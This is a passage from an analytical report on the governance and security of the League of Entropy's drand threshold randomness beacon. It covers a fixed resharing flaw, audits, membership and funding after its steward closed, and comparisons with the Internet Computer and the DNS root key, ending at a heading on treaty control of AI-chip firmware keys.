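The League was safe from a lone attacker once ten of the other 19 nodes had upgraded. With 20 nodes and a threshold of 11, an attacker with one node needed ten other vulnerable nodes to take part in the first resharing, and only nine remained.

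StorSwift was itself a member, so it could have exploited the flaw instead of reporting it. A company that wants a public service to work has little reason to exploit one, but a state that found a similar flaw affecting a key it shared with rivals might keep the flaw secret for later use.

### Would anyone have noticed an attack?

McClurg wrote that the team knew nobody had exploited the flaw on any major installation, because an attack would have been "loud and immediately obvious to many stakeholders". This is fairly convincing for the League, because an attacker using the sequence above would have had to remove 17 of 20 nodes. Those nodes could no longer have contributed valid partial signatures, and at least some of their operators would probably have seen errors.

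Outsiders would have noticed much less, since the public key would have stayed the same and the signatures valid. Members would have had to be watching to notice the change, and drand's guidance for operators recommends alerts for events such as restarts, logins and a rise in logged errors, but not for an unscheduled ceremony or a fall in the threshold.

The attack could also have been quick. With the three 30-second phases in drand's example, four resharings would take up to about six minutes, plus the time for each new group to take over. An operator woken by an alert might have found the key already exposed. An attack would have been conspicuous, which is good evidence that none happened but would have been poor protection against one.

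An attacker might have tried to restore the original group afterwards to limit the disruption to minutes. But each node stores an epoch number that goes up with every completed ceremony. Members could compare it with their list of scheduled ceremonies to detect any extra ones. McClurg does not mention such a check. The team's assurance also covers only major installations, and other groups may have run the same open-source software without telling anyone.

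### Why reviewers and auditors missed it

The developers worked on the rewrite from 2022 until mid-2023. McClurg says they reviewed every line, but it is easy to miss the larger picture when reviewing 70,000 lines. In this case, the service definition was harmless until someone ran it on an interface other members could reach.

The tests checked that nodes could communicate, and they passed because of the flaw. A test that sent an operator command from another member's node and expected a refusal would have failed. The fallback that disrupted the testnet in February 2024 had also begun as a convenience for testing.

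Outside auditors examined only the changes to the cryptography. Such audits are useful because they can find flaws like one drand previously had. Baird's *Rogue Key Attack on Gennaro et al. DKG* describes how n − t + 2 colluding members could choose the joint private key during key generation. One of them, the attacker, waits for the other members' commitments and then publishes a commitment that cancels them out, leaving a public key whose private key the attacker knows. The attacker cannot compute correct shares for everyone, so the accomplices falsely confirm theirs.

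In a network of eight nodes with a threshold of six, like the League's in 2019, four members could have carried out this attack. drand's developers responded by choosing a threshold closer to half the number of nodes. With nine nodes and a threshold of five, as in July 2020, the attack would have taken six members, when any five could already compute the key without it.

An auditor could find Baird's attack by studying the equations, but the equations in version 2 were correct. Brandão and colleagues warned in 2018 that an abstract security model is not enough to assess a threshold scheme, and they wanted descriptions to cover the communication interfaces as well. ChainSecurity's *SSV DKGTool*, an audit of software that creates shared keys for Ethereum validators, covered the surrounding tool but excluded the key-generation code and the cryptographic library, which was the opposite of drand's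 gap.

A broader audit need not take long. Trail of Bits' *DV Labs Charon Pedersen DKG* (2026) describes a two-week review that found nine problems in another shared-key system. In one, the software failed to validate the threshold, and in another, new members did not check the dealers' commitments during resharing. But drand's team had been unable to fund a bug bounty, a reward for outsiders who report flaws, and was still hoping to raise money for more audits. McClurg also said there would be no more rewrites on that scale, because drand was essentially finished.

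### Running more than one program

An early description of StorSwift's Rust project, *drand-rs*, gives the members' dependence on the same software as a reason for writing a second program.

By January 2026 the project had reached beta but had no official releases. According to StorSwift's *Drand-rs*, the project's nodes can take part in ceremonies and sign alongside nodes that run the original program. StorSwift published measurements from its own mainnet node as it switched over, but discouraged use on mainnet until someone had audited the code. The project had no plans to let a Rust node lead a ceremony, so the League would still need the original program to change its membership.

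A second program protects the key only if enough nodes run it. Suppose a network has 20 nodes and a threshold of 11, and no program runs on more than nine nodes. A flaw like the one in version 2 would then give an attacker with one node at most nine others, for a total of ten, which is one too few to reshare. If a bug crashed all nine nodes running one program, the remaining 11 could still sign. Keeping each program to nine nodes or fewer would require at least three programs.

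Three programs contain more bugs than one, so the members would have more emergencies, but they would be less likely to lose the key. Suppose each program has a 10% chance per year of a flaw that gives an attacker control of the nodes running it, and the flaws are independent. With one program on every node, the chance of losing the key is 10%. With three programs on six or seven nodes each, the chance that at least one has such a flaw rises to 27%, but the attacker needs flaws in at least two of them to control 11 nodes, and the chance of that is 2.8%.

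The programs also have to work together, and drand's ceremonies had often failed even when everyone ran versions of the same program. A small team might protect the key better by spending its money on one well-audited program than on three unaudited ones.

Separate programs can also share flaws. A compatible program must handle the same messages as version 2, so its author could have copied version 2's combined service along with them. Programmers who follow the same published protocol can also make the same omission. Trail of Bits' *Breaking the shared key in threshold signature schemes* (2024) describes how one participant in key generation could make later signing attempts fail. With many resharing methods, the same attack could make an existing key permanently unusable. Trail of Bits' *Pedersen DKG vulnerability disclosure* (2024) lists multiple clients that were warned.

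Extra programs do not help if the cryptography itself is weak, because every correct implementation shares the weakness. In December 2026, *Ethereum Foundation says widely used cryptography is weak* (Abrams, 2026) reported the foundation's warning that today's computers could attack a system used by privacy apps such as Tornado Cash.

The Rust project helped drand before it was ready for production, because its author had to read the original code closely and found the flaw while doing so.

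### Limits outside the drand program

Members could instead enforce some rules, such as a fixed minimum threshold, outside the program, where a flaw in drand could not change them. If every member had kept its share in a separate device that rejected any resharing with a threshold below 11, the attacker could not have taken the first step in the table.

That rule alone would not be enough. The attacker could have kept its own node and ten honest ones, then added ten new nodes under its control. The new group would have had 21 nodes and a threshold of 11, and the attacker would have held 11 shares after a single resharing. The new nodes would have had to get past the other members' firewalls, but a safer device would also check the new group against a list of approved members.

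Setting the minimum much higher creates another problem. By Baird's formula, with a threshold of 16 out of 20, just six colluding members could choose the key during key generation. Baird proposes having every member publish a hash of its commitments before anyone reveals theirs.

Another safeguard is to have a person at each site confirm every change by pressing a button on a separate device, which a remote attacker could not do. Version 2 already had operators accept proposals, but its nodes could not verify that the command came from an operator. Pressing the button would add little work, since the League of Entropy planned only one resharing ceremony per quarter for 2026.

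People can still approve the wrong thing. The security firm BlockSec describes an April 2026 attack on the cryptocurrency platform Drift, in which the attacker used phishing or misleading requests to get two of five authorized signers to approve malicious transactions in advance. The attacker kept the approvals until a convenient moment, then used them to take control. A confirmation device should therefore show the new members and threshold on its own screen, and approvals should expire quickly.

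drand's guidance recommends a PIN-protected device for the keys operators use to log in, but only encrypted disks for the files on the node. Storing shares in hardware would make them harder to copy, but would not by itself have stopped an attack using the version 2 flaw. The attacker would not have needed to copy the other members' shares, because their nodes would have used those shares to deal pieces to a smaller group. A hardware device that carried out every command from its node would have done the same. To stop the attack, the device would have to check the proposed group itself and wait for its operator's approval.

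## Members, funding and the loss of the maintaining company, 2019 to 2026

Randamu released its fix for the version 2 flaw one day after StorSwift reported it. A year later the company no longer existed. According to the notice on its code archive, it shut down in February 2026 because it could not raise the money it needed. The League kept signing, because each member had its own server and its own share. But the members now needed someone else to write the software, organize the ceremonies and deal with security reports, work that Protocol Labs and then Randamu had done as steward.

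### Counting the members

The League has given several membership figures, often undated, and they do not all agree. This table lists them with the node counts from its networks. A dash marks a missing figure.

| Date | Organizations | Nodes | Threshold | Countries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2019 | 5 | 8 | 6 | 3 |
| August 2020 | 14 | 9 | 5 | 6 |
| December 2020 | 15 | 22 | 12 | – |
| March 2021 | 16 | – | – | – |
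| March 2023 | 17 | – | – | – |
| July 2023 (fastnet) | – | 21 | 11 | – |
| 2024 or early 2025 | 24 | – | – | 11 |
| March 2025 | – | 20 | 11 | – |
| Mid-2026 | 15 | – | – | – |

The five founders came from the United States, Switzerland and Chile, and at the August 2020 launch drand (2020) counted partners in six countries. Adding QRL and ZenGo to that month's 14 members makes 16, which matches the number on an older version of drand's partner page, so that version probably dates from before March 2022, when StorSwift joined.

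After that, the member counts are inconsistent. The order in drand's *Automata Network Joins the LoE!* would make StorSwift the 17th member, IPFS Force the 18th and Automata Network the 19th. But when Automata joined in March 2023, drand called it the 17th member and the first from Singapore. Either at least two members had left by then, or drand wasn't counting some that had only reached the testnet.

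The highest count comes from League of Entropy's *Providing publicly verifiable Decentralized Randomness as a Service*, which claims "over twenty independent organizations" and has a directory of 24 partners. Protocol Labs' *Distributed randomness beacon*, a team page from about 2023, gives a similar figure. The directory is probably out of date, because it lists no partner in Spain, although a Spanish university joined in July 2025. It also includes organizations that host only relays, so some of the 24 may never have held a key share.

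The most recent figure is 15, from drand's current partner page. That page separates mainnet members from testnet members, who are still proving themselves, and from alumni, who have left. The fall from 24 to 15 may come partly from stricter counting, so it does not mean that nine share holders left.

The League was still recruiting members in its steward's last year. Randamu (2025) announced on 1 July that Chengdu University of Information Technology had joined, and on 9 July that the Universitat Politècnica de Catalunya in Barcelona had joined too (Randamu, 2025). Both universities set up nodes, but new operators start on the testnet, so they may not have received shares of a production key. An undated press release in Journal of Cyber Policy, *ZKV Joins the League of Entropy to Strengthen the Global Network*, announced a third newcomer, the zero-knowledge cryptography company ZKV.

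drand's signatures cannot settle the count, but the group file could. Each node has a copy, so any member could publish an exact figure.

### How many organizations make a quorum

A threshold is a number of nodes, and some organizations have more than one node. drand's status page still showed three mainnet nodes for Protocol Labs in February 2026. EPFL has had nodes at both DEDIS and C4DT. EPFL and C4DT were also listed separately among the 14 members in August 2020.

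As a rough calculation, suppose the 15 organizations of mid-2026 run 20 nodes with a threshold of 11, the node count and threshold of March 2025. If each organization has at least one node, five nodes are left over. Any five organizations then have at most ten nodes, one too few to sign. Six organizations that include all those with extra nodes have 11, so they could sign or compute the private key. Five that include all those with extra nodes could halt the network by withdrawing their ten. This is true however the extra nodes are distributed. If each organization had one node and the threshold were 8, it would take eight organizations to sign or to halt the network.

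The real numbers could be lower, since some of the 15 may have nodes only on the testnet. Members listed separately can also share an operator. Randamu ran Protocol Labs' nodes, and the League of Entropy's directory also listed Randamu as a separate member, based in Zürich.

Membership is more concentrated by country than by organization. Of the 24 partners in the directory, eight list the United States (two of them together with other countries), six list Switzerland and three list China. The other countries are Canada, Chile, France, Germany, Portugal, Singapore, South Africa and the United Kingdom. If each partner had one share, the threshold would be at least 13. The 14 partners in the United States and Switzerland could then sign without anyone else. They could also halt the network, which would take 12 partners. No single country's partners could do either on their own.

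A company's share can be stored outside its home country. The League's records for individual nodes also list locations, with C4DT's node in Lausanne, hosted by Switch, the Swiss universities' network, and QRL's in EU-West-2, Amazon's name for its London data centers. A cloud company that hosts a node can switch it off and may be able to read its memory, so a group that wants 11 independent share holders also has to check how many of them rent from the same company.

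StorSwift, a Chinese company, has run a mainnet node alongside American companies such as Cloudflare, so Chinese and American organizations have held shares of the same key. But none of them joined on behalf of a government, and they all wanted the same random numbers.

### Joining the League and staying in it

The League drafted its first governance model in 2020, when it turned the experiment into a production service. drand explained at the time that the network would not be secure if one entity had complete control over it. The model set rules for running the network and a procedure for admitting members.

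The League admits new members on the same schedule as its resharing ceremonies. According to drand (2021), it evaluates candidates, votes on them and admits new members every quarter. Applicants fill in a form or write to a mailing list, and an existing member replies. They need experience of running critical infrastructure. Accepted applicants first run a node on the testnet, then move to mainnet once they have shown that they can keep it running.

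The equipment costs little. drand's guidance for operators specifies a processor comparable to one of Amazon's smallest rented machines, 8 GB of memory and 32 GB of storage. Most of the effort goes into looking after the node. Operators are supposed to log in through a separate gateway machine with two-factor authentication, keep a fixed network address that other members can add to their firewalls, and make sure that known people are responsible and reachable. If someone breaks into a node, its operator should tell the other members immediately. To keep members independent of each other, operators who use a content delivery network (a set of servers that store and pass on copies of the random values) should not choose one that belongs to another member, such as Cloudflare.

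The guidance includes no contract, deposit or fine for operators who fall short, as cLabs did when it stopped upgrading its testnet node in 2024. The other members can leave an unresponsive organization out of the next resharing, but this requires a ceremony and does little to deter an organization that has already lost interest.

The League also does not pay its members. In early 2023 Psaras and colleagues planned to investigate incentives for members who contributed time and resources. Members that joined in 2025 gave other reasons for joining. For example, Chengdu's university said in Randamu's announcement that its research would gain credibility and international contacts. Such motives can last for years at a university with an interested professor, but they may disappear when the professor leaves.

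### From Protocol Labs to Randamu

Protocol Labs became the steward when it rebuilt drand in 2020. It had a strong reason to pay for the work because its own blockchain, Filecoin, could not produce blocks without the beacon. A year after the relaunch, drand had a new project lead and was hiring engineers.

Protocol Labs then decided to break itself up into a network of independent companies. In *Announcing Randamu!*, Romailler, McClurg and colleagues told the League that Protocol Labs, its steward for four years, was spinning off the drand team. The announcement is undated but describes version 2 as still to come, so it probably appeared in the first half of 2024. The new company, Randamu, would maintain the software, organize the network and run Protocol Labs' nodes for it. Its founders wrote that they did not expect the League's arrangements to change, but would put the question to a vote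 in the League's governance channel on Slack.

The members were in a poor position to reject Randamu. The people who knew the software best had already moved there, so a vote against the company would have left the League without experienced maintainers. Their move also made the handover smooth. Romailler and McClurg had worked on drand at Protocol Labs and continued at Randamu, so the League did not have to train anyone new.

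The source of funding did change. Protocol Labs had paid for drand out of a larger business that needed it, but Randamu had to attract investors or sell something. The random numbers were free, and Randamu could not have billed its heaviest users because it had no way to identify them. Romailler and colleagues instead planned commercial products based on threshold cryptography, some of which would use drand.

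On 19 May 2025 the company launched a non-profit body in Zug, the Threshold Association, to govern threshold networks, including drand. According to Randamu (2025), the Association would issue a cryptocurrency token called $DCIPHER to reward operators for running their nodes securely and honestly. Operator councils would certify that nodes were reliable. These plans would have given the League pay for its members and a formal check on their work, both of which it lacked.

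The token would also have brought a new risk, because operators who join for payment may leave when its price falls. If several left at once, the network would lose nodes just when it had the least money to replace them. The plan may never have been carried out. By June 2026, Threshold Association's *Advancing Threshold Cryptography* described the League and drand as the association's two main initiatives without mentioning a token or councils.

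### Who maintains drand now

Randamu closed nine months after launching the Association. drand's blog had not announced the closure as of June 2026, when the latest post on drand's website was from August 2025. The clearest public statement of the closure is a notice on Randamu's GitHub page inviting people to use its code and to get in touch through drand's website.

On 20 July 2026 an administrator archived that GitHub organization, which made its 34 code repositories read-only. They include Randamu's commercial projects and drand-client-rs, a Rust program for fetching drand's values. Developers who depend on that program can still copy it but will have to fix it themselves. drand's main program was not archived, because it belongs to a separate organization under drand's own name.

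Two organizations have some claim to be the steward. The Threshold Association states that it operates and maintains the League and develops the drand software. Randamu's former chief executive, Watson, lists stewardship of the League and drand among the duties of a continuing advisory role at Protocol Labs. The two claims are compatible. Most likely, a few people from the old team carry on under the Association's name with help from Protocol Labs. But an operator could not learn from either claim who must respond to a security report that arrives overnight.

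Randamu's staff could also have kept copies of up to four key shares after the closure, because they had run Protocol Labs' three nodes and may have run another for the company itself. Signing takes 11 shares, and nobody has suggested that the staff misused any. But when a company closes, somebody has to delete any shares left on its laptops, backups and cloud accounts. A prompt resharing would give the members new shares that can't be combined with the old ones.

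### What the 2026 grant pays for

Drand's funding now comes from the Filecoin side again. Rekhan and Daniels (2026) announced in *Filecoin ProPGF Batch 2 (General Track)* on 3 March that one of Protocol Labs' grant programs would give the "Drand Team" $120,000 for operation and maintenance. The team's application was one of 16 that succeeded out of 102.

The work has four milestones, one for each quarter of 2026. The League of Entropy's entry in the grant tracker lists a resharing ceremony in every quarter, along with upkeep of the software and relays and an on-call rotation, in which engineers take turns being available if something breaks. If the grant covers the whole year, it comes to $30,000 a quarter. Even if all of it went to the on-call rotation, leaving nothing for programming, audits or servers, it would pay less than $14 for each of the year's 8,760 hours.

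The same grant program gave far more to software that relies on drand. It awarded $504,000 to Forest and $300,000 to Venus, two of the packages that people use to run Filecoin. If either failed, operators could switch to another, but Filecoin has no second beacon. The comparison is not entirely fair, since drand's developers regard their software as essentially finished and the members pay for their own nodes. But drand's grant leaves little money for a serious emergency.

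It also makes the League more dependent on one organization. Protocol Labs has three nodes, and its program now pays the maintainers. In the same round, the program awarded $642,000 to ChainSafe and $78,000 to StorSwift, both League members, for work on Filecoin. Nothing suggests that these grants give it any claim on the companies' shares. But a group that wants independent members should check who funds them as well as who owns them.

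The grant tracker lists the four ceremonies but has no completion reports for them, so it is uncertain whether they took place. The missing reports are weak evidence that the ceremonies failed, because the League has announced few dates for its routine ceremonies since 2021. The first payment also came late. In March, when two thirds of the first quarter had passed, Rekhan and Daniels wrote that the program still had to sign agreements and check recipients.

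Users cannot tell, but the members could settle this by publishing each network's epoch number, which is the number of ceremonies it has completed. A funder could reasonably ask for that number before paying for the milestone.

### Signing without a steward

The beacon kept running after Randamu closed in February 2026. drand reported no incidents in the second half of that month. On 23 May the raffle service TrueNorth used a signature from quicknet to pick two winning tickets (TrueNorth, *Draw Details*, 2026). Outside developers were still building on the network in August, when future-drand appeared on GitHub a month after Randamu's archive froze. The tool lets programs on Ethereum and similar blockchains use quicknet's values.

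The design should achieve this, since no step in signing a round requires the steward. If Randamu's closure had taken offline Protocol Labs' three nodes and one of Randamu's own, a network of 20 would have had 16 left, five more than the threshold.

Maintenance is different because the effects of losing it take time to appear. On the testnet, a third of the nodes dropped out over about nine months while the network kept signing. If mainnet lost nodes at that rate after Randamu's closure, and nobody repaired or replaced them, its 20 nodes would fall to ten after about 15 months, around the middle of 2027, and signing would stop. A beacon that was still running in August 2026 could therefore be well maintained or already losing nodes.

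That estimate may be too pessimistic, because most of the testnet's trouble came with new versions or ceremonies. A network whose software nobody changes avoids such trouble for a while, but it is still exposed to existing flaws in the software and to changes elsewhere, such as an operating system update or a hosting company closing a data center.

Users who have built the key into their own products would be the last to notice. According to future-drand, its current version will stop working if drand halts or moves to a new network, leaving recovery to the developers who use it. Its security assumptions cover collusion among a threshold of operators but do not mention the maintainer.

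The version 2 flaw shows what the League would lack in an emergency without Randamu. StorSwift's engineer knew whom to tell, Randamu had staff who could write a fix overnight, and the members trusted the company enough to install it. If the engineer had reported the flaw a year later, the report would have arrived in the month Randamu shut down. The engineer might have been able to write the fix, but the members would have had to decide quickly whether to run code from another member.

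That decision would have been serious, because members install whatever the steward releases. A malicious version running on 11 nodes could collect 11 shares, so the threshold does not protect against the person who publishes the software. Whoever took over Randamu's work also gained that power.

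## What other shared-key systems have gone through

The League's troubles might come from its small size and its reliance on volunteers, so this section compares it with two larger systems. The Internet Computer is a blockchain that uses threshold keys, as drand does, but pays the owners of its machines. The root of the internet's domain name system (DNS) keeps its key whole inside secure hardware, which volunteers from many countries help to unlock, instead of using a threshold key.

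### Groups of paid machines

The Internet Computer runs other people's programs on machines that belong to many independent owners. DFINITY, a Swiss foundation, develops the software. The machines work in groups called subnets, and the members of each subnet hold shares of a BLS key. The Internet Computer's *Subnet Keys and Subnet Signatures* explains that a subnet uses its key to sign results for users, sign messages to other subnets and produce random numbers.

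The design allows just under a third of a group's machines to be faulty. In a group of 13, up to four can be faulty, and nine must cooperate to sign a result. Forging a result therefore requires corrupting nine machines, and the group halts if five are absent. drand's rule of just over half would set the signing threshold at seven.

The higher threshold prevents a group from signing two contradictory results. Any two sets of nine machines out of 13 have at least five in common. At most four are faulty, so at least one honest machine belongs to both sets, and it will not sign both results. Two sets of seven might have only one machine in common, and that one could be corrupt. drand can use a lower threshold because its members cannot choose what they sign. The Internet Computer's groups use a separate key for random numbers, with a threshold of just over a third, or five out of 13.

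Some groups also hold keys that control bitcoins and other assets on outside blockchains, so thieves have more to gain from stealing these keys than from stealing drand's. According to Internet Computer's *Chain-key cryptography*, groups of at least 34 machines hold the production versions of these keys and reshare each one to a backup group, which can take over without a new public key if the first group fails. The League has no backup group, but having one also gives thieves a second place to steal a full set of shares.

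### Replacing a machine by vote

People who hold the Internet Computer's token, ICP, vote on replacements through a system that runs on the blockchain itself. The developer forum's *Subnet Management* thread for one group shows a typical case, proposal 135431, to replace a single dead machine. According to the proposal, swapping a second machine would not have spread the group more widely among owners and places.

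Once voters approve a change, the software reshares the key automatically. DFINITY's protocol does not need messages to arrive by a deadline, and it succeeds even if up to a third of the machines have crashed or are corrupt. This avoids most of the scheduling trouble the League had with its ceremonies.

As with drand, resharing makes a removed machine's share useless only if enough of the other machines delete their old shares. The documentation overstates the protection by leaving out this condition. The Internet Computer has an advantage here because its machines run standard software that can delete old shares automatically, but an owner who copied a share beforehand could still keep the copy.

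The votes leave a public record of which machines hold shares, something the League has never provided. Outsiders use it to check whether the owners are really independent. In *Subnet Management*, a pseudonymous voter called Lorimer reviewed a replacement in the group that runs the voting system. Lorimer supported the change but pointed out that two machines in the group came from a cluster of connected owners, when the rules allowed only one. According to a notice in the same group's *Subnet Management* thread, DFINITY had three machines in the group but owned only two data centers. DFINITY planned to seek a formal exception because the three machines would help with recovery if the group failed.

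Votes also decide which software the machines run. The threshold protects a group's key from dishonest machine owners, but a majority of the voting power could still hand the key to machines of its choice or install software that collects the shares.

### What the owners earn

The Internet Computer pays owners monthly for each machine they contribute, in newly created ICP tokens. *Node Provider Remuneration* (2026) sets the rates in XDR, the International Monetary Fund's reserve unit, which is worth somewhat more than a US dollar. The amount is converted to ICP at the token's average price over the previous 30 days. Owners therefore receive more tokens when the price falls, which partly protects them from the kind of drop in income that Randamu's planned token might have caused.

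The rates also discourage anyone from owning too many machines. Under the formula that has applied to newer machines since 2023, the nth machine in a country earns

(estimated cost over four years × 2 × rⁿ⁻¹)/48

per month, where r depends on the country. In the United States, r is 0.7 and the estimated cost is 31,034 XDR, or about 647 a month. The first machine earns about 1,294 XDR, the second 906 and the third 634, so a third machine would lose money. In Colombia, where r is 0.95, the first 14 would each earn more than they cost.

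Owners of unreliable machines can lose up to 80% of their pay. The League has no such penalty.

This is expensive by the League's standards. At the rate for a first machine in the United States, 13 machines would cost about 202,000 XDR a year, which is more than the $120,000 that drand received for maintenance in 2026. The Internet Computer has to create tokens to cover the cost, which dilutes existing ones. In 2026 DFINITY proposed lower payments for older machines as part of a plan to cut annual token creation from 9.72% to 5.42%.

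The plan also included smaller groups of machines with SEV, a processor feature that encrypts a running system's memory so that the machine's owner can't read it. If SEV works, owners will find it much harder to copy their key shares. But a group of seven machines would need only five signers, and a flaw in SEV could expose all their shares at once.

### Eight hours without progress

Pay and automatic resharing did not prevent a long halt on Sunday, 15 September 2024. At 15:16 UTC, every machine in a group called lhg73 began to crash and restart repeatedly. DFINITY traced the cause to a check a programmer had added in October 2022. The check stopped the program if a certain account balance fell during a cleanup step, which could not happen when the check was written. Later changes made it possible, in particular a rule that set money aside when a group storing more than 450 GiB needed more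 storage. The lhg73 group stored about 500 GiB.

All the machines in a group run the same programs on the same data, so they all failed at the same step. A lower threshold or more machines would not have helped.

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 15:16 | The machines start crashing |
| 16:24 | An alert reaches the engineer on duty |
| 16:51 | Engineers suspect the outdated check |
| 18:03 | A corrected version is ready |
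| 18:53 | The group is halted for recovery |
| 21:26 | The correction passes its tests |
| 22:19 | Voters have approved the new version |
| 23:14 | The group is working again |

Engineers found the likely cause within half an hour of the alert, and their fix only removed the check. They spent most of the remaining five hours on tests, which failed at first, and on the recovery. To recover, they had to copy the group's data, replay its latest blocks and give the machines a common point to resume from. DFINITY later concluded that its procedure for urgent fixes was too long and difficult to follow during an incident.

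Voters could still act because the voting system runs on a different group from the one that stalled, and that group was still working. *Subnet `lhg73` is stalled* records that they voted to halt lhg73, and they then approved the new software. If the voting group itself stalled, no one could vote on a fix, which is presumably why DFINITY wanted three machines there for recovery.

*Postmortem* (Lorimer, 2025) links to accounts of two other stalls of lhg73 in 2024, one of which also involved the rule for reserving money. Another group, uzr34, stopped for 2 hours and 36 minutes in May 2024. DFINITY's *Post Mortem* attributes this to a software update that required a data field missing from some leftover records. The League had made much the same mistake with IPFS Force's key file three months earlier.

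### The key to the internet's address book

The domain name system translates names such as example.org into numeric addresses. Servers called resolvers look up the names for users, and many check a chain of signatures. The root key authenticates the key for .org, which authenticates the key for example.org. A resolver therefore needs to store only the root's public key, much as a program that uses drand stores only the League's. If a resolver that checks signatures has the wrong root key, its users soon lose access to almost every website.

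The Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN), a non-profit in California, holds the private key. It keeps copies in hardware security modules, devices that sign messages without releasing the key, at two sites in El Segundo, California, and Culpeper, Virginia. In a normal year, staff and volunteers meet at one of the sites every three months for a filmed ceremony, where they use the root key to sign working keys for the coming quarter. The company Verisign uses these for everyday signatures.

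Seven volunteers serve each site. Each has a physical key to a box inside a safe, and the box contains a smart card. Any three of the seven cards can activate the signing device. A site can therefore hold a ceremony unless at least five of its volunteers are missing, in which case ICANN could use the other site. ICANN also has a backup in case all the devices fail. It is distributed among seven keyholders, five of whom must cooperate to restore it, according to PortSwigger's *Important insights gleaned from first-ever root key roll, says ICANN*.

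The cards only unlock the device and do not produce partial signatures. Someone who extracted the key from a single device would therefore not need any volunteers, whereas a thief who broke into one drand node would get only one share. But the volunteers meet in one room and can watch what the device signs, so an attacker on the internet could not have approved a ceremony in their name. The flaw in version 2 of drand could have let an attacker do that to drand's operators.

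### A jammed safe and a pandemic

On 11 February 2020, the day before a scheduled ceremony in El Segundo, the lock failed on a safe that held necessary equipment. Enough volunteers were available, but they could not hold the ceremony without the equipment. Staff opened the safe, and the ceremony took place on 16 February, four days late.

The safe stayed locked for several days, but this did not affect the domain name system. The ceremony was for signatures that Verisign would start to use in April, so ICANN had weeks to spare. A randomness beacon such as drand cannot produce signatures in advance, because anyone who saw them early would know the future random values. A few minutes without a quorum can therefore stop drand.

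Two months later, the pandemic posed a harder problem because the volunteers could not travel. Several sent their box keys to ICANN's staff in tamper-evident bags. The staff opened the boxes and ran the April ceremony while volunteers watched over the internet. The staff also signed nine months' worth of working keys instead of three, so the next ceremony could wait until February 2021.

These changes kept the domain name system running but weakened the separation between staff and volunteers. For that ceremony, the staff had both the devices and the means to unlock them. The remote volunteers could see and report misconduct but could no longer prevent it by refusing to hand over a card. Signing nine months in advance also gave Verisign authority for longer than usual. ICANN could make these changes because the volunteers trusted its staff enough to mail them the keys.

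### Why the first replacement took a year longer

ICANN began using the root key in 2010 and planned to replace it on 11 October 2017. Resolvers that follow the RFC 5011 standard can add a new root key automatically. ICANN publishes the new public key in a list signed with the old one, and a resolver that sees the new key there for 30 days adds it to the keys it trusts. The wait gives ICANN time to react if someone steals the old key and tries to introduce a false replacement with it.

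Some resolvers don't follow the standard. Some have a fixed list of keys, and others cannot save new keys they learn. Shortly before the planned key change, a new reporting feature showed that some resolvers trusted only the old key, so ICANN postponed the change. In CircleID's *A closer look at postponing of root zone KSK rollover decision* (2017), Verisign welcomed the delay, saying that the data gave a minimum for how much might break and that no security problem required replacing the key quickly.

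The reports were hard to interpret because a resolver that trusted only the old key might serve a whole city or a single forgotten computer. ICANN's *The recent KSK rollover summary and next steps* (2018) calls them "confusing signals". After a year of analysis and outreach, ICANN made the change at 16:00 UTC on 11 October 2018. It had agreed with outside experts on how much disruption would justify going back to the old key. According to ICANN's *First Root KSK Rollover Successfully Completed* (2018), the few problems were far below that level.

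ICANN at least received reports from some of the resolvers. The League had nothing similar to go on when it postponed fastnet's shutdown.

### The replacement of October 2026

The second key lasted eight years, longer than ICANN had intended. In July 2026 ICANN attributed the delay to the pandemic and to a later change of security hardware that required a new key. Keeping a whole key inside a device makes the key harder to steal but can also tie it to that type of device. The League avoids this problem by resharing its key.

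ICANN published the new key on 11 January 2025, 21 months before it was due to replace the old one, whereas the League at first gave fastnet's users a little over three months. By July 2026, more than 95% of the resolvers that reported their keys had adopted the new key. An unknown number of resolvers do not report their keys.

The switch took place as planned on 11 October 2026. On 15 October, ICANN said that the change was complete but that it was assessing reports of affected systems, according to *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026), a notice from JPRS, the company that runs Japan's .jp domain. Domain Brief's *Der Schlüsselwechsel der Root-Zone ist ohne größere bekannte Störungen angelaufen* found no major disruption in the first days but described two isolated failures. An administrator reported that older Ubuntu servers could no longer look up signed domains, which left emails undelivered.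 The owner of an ASUS router found that its firmware contained only the old key. Resolvers could keep the old list of keys in memory for up to two days, so some faults would have appeared late.

In the last step, ICANN will revoke the old key on 11 January 2027. It will mark the key as revoked and sign that notice with the old key, and resolvers that follow RFC 5011 will then stop trusting it. drand has no such way to revoke a key. But revocation works only on equipment that receives the notice and can process it.

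ICANN is already preparing another key replacement, this time with a different signature method. ICANN's *Public Comment Summary Report* (2026) records 12 responses to the proposal, ranging from broad support to technical concerns. Domain Brief reports that ICANN will generate the new key in 2027 and phase out the old method in 2029. By contrast, when the League changed its curve in 2020, it had no production users to wait for.

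### The three systems side by side

| | League of Entropy | Internet Computer | DNS root |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who holds the key | Volunteer organizations, one share per node | Paid machine owners, one share per machine in each group | ICANN, in secure hardware that volunteers help to unlock |
| Who must cooperate | 11 of 20 nodes (March 2025) | 9 machines in a group of 13, to sign a result | 3 of 7 cardholders at a site, with ICANN's staff |
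| How members are replaced | Members vote, then reshare in a ceremony | Token holders vote, then the software reshares | ICANN appoints new volunteers and reissues access |
| Worst known interruption | None reported on mainnet since July 2020; about 45 minutes on the testnet | 7 hours 58 minutes for one group in September 2024 | No halt in signing; one ceremony four days late |
| How the public key changed | New networks with new keys in 2020 and 2023 | Stays the same when machines change | The old key introduced its successor in 2018 and 2026 |
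| Who pays | Members pay for nodes; a Filecoin grant pays for maintenance | Token holders, through newly created tokens | ICANN, mainly from domain name fees |

Paid operators evidently have trouble with software too, as the League's volunteers do. DFINITY had paid machine owners, engineers on call and automatic resharing, yet a single outdated check stopped one group for almost eight hours. DFINITY's groups also have more ways to fail, because they do far more than drand, which signs one short message every few seconds. drand's better record on mainnet may be due as much to its simpler task as to its operators' care.

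Each of the three systems also relies on one organization more than its quorum suggests. DFINITY wrote the fix for lhg73, ICANN's staff ran the pandemic ceremony with borrowed keys, and drand's steward supplied the fix for version 2. In each case, the people with shares or cards mostly had to trust that organization because they could not have done its work themselves in the time available.

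## What treaty parties would sign for AI chips

Everyone else currently has to trust the manufacturer of an AI chip, which has the authority to sign the chip's firmware. A treaty could transfer some of that authority to a group of states. Unlike drand's members, those states would have to decide what to sign.

### What a chip key could authorize

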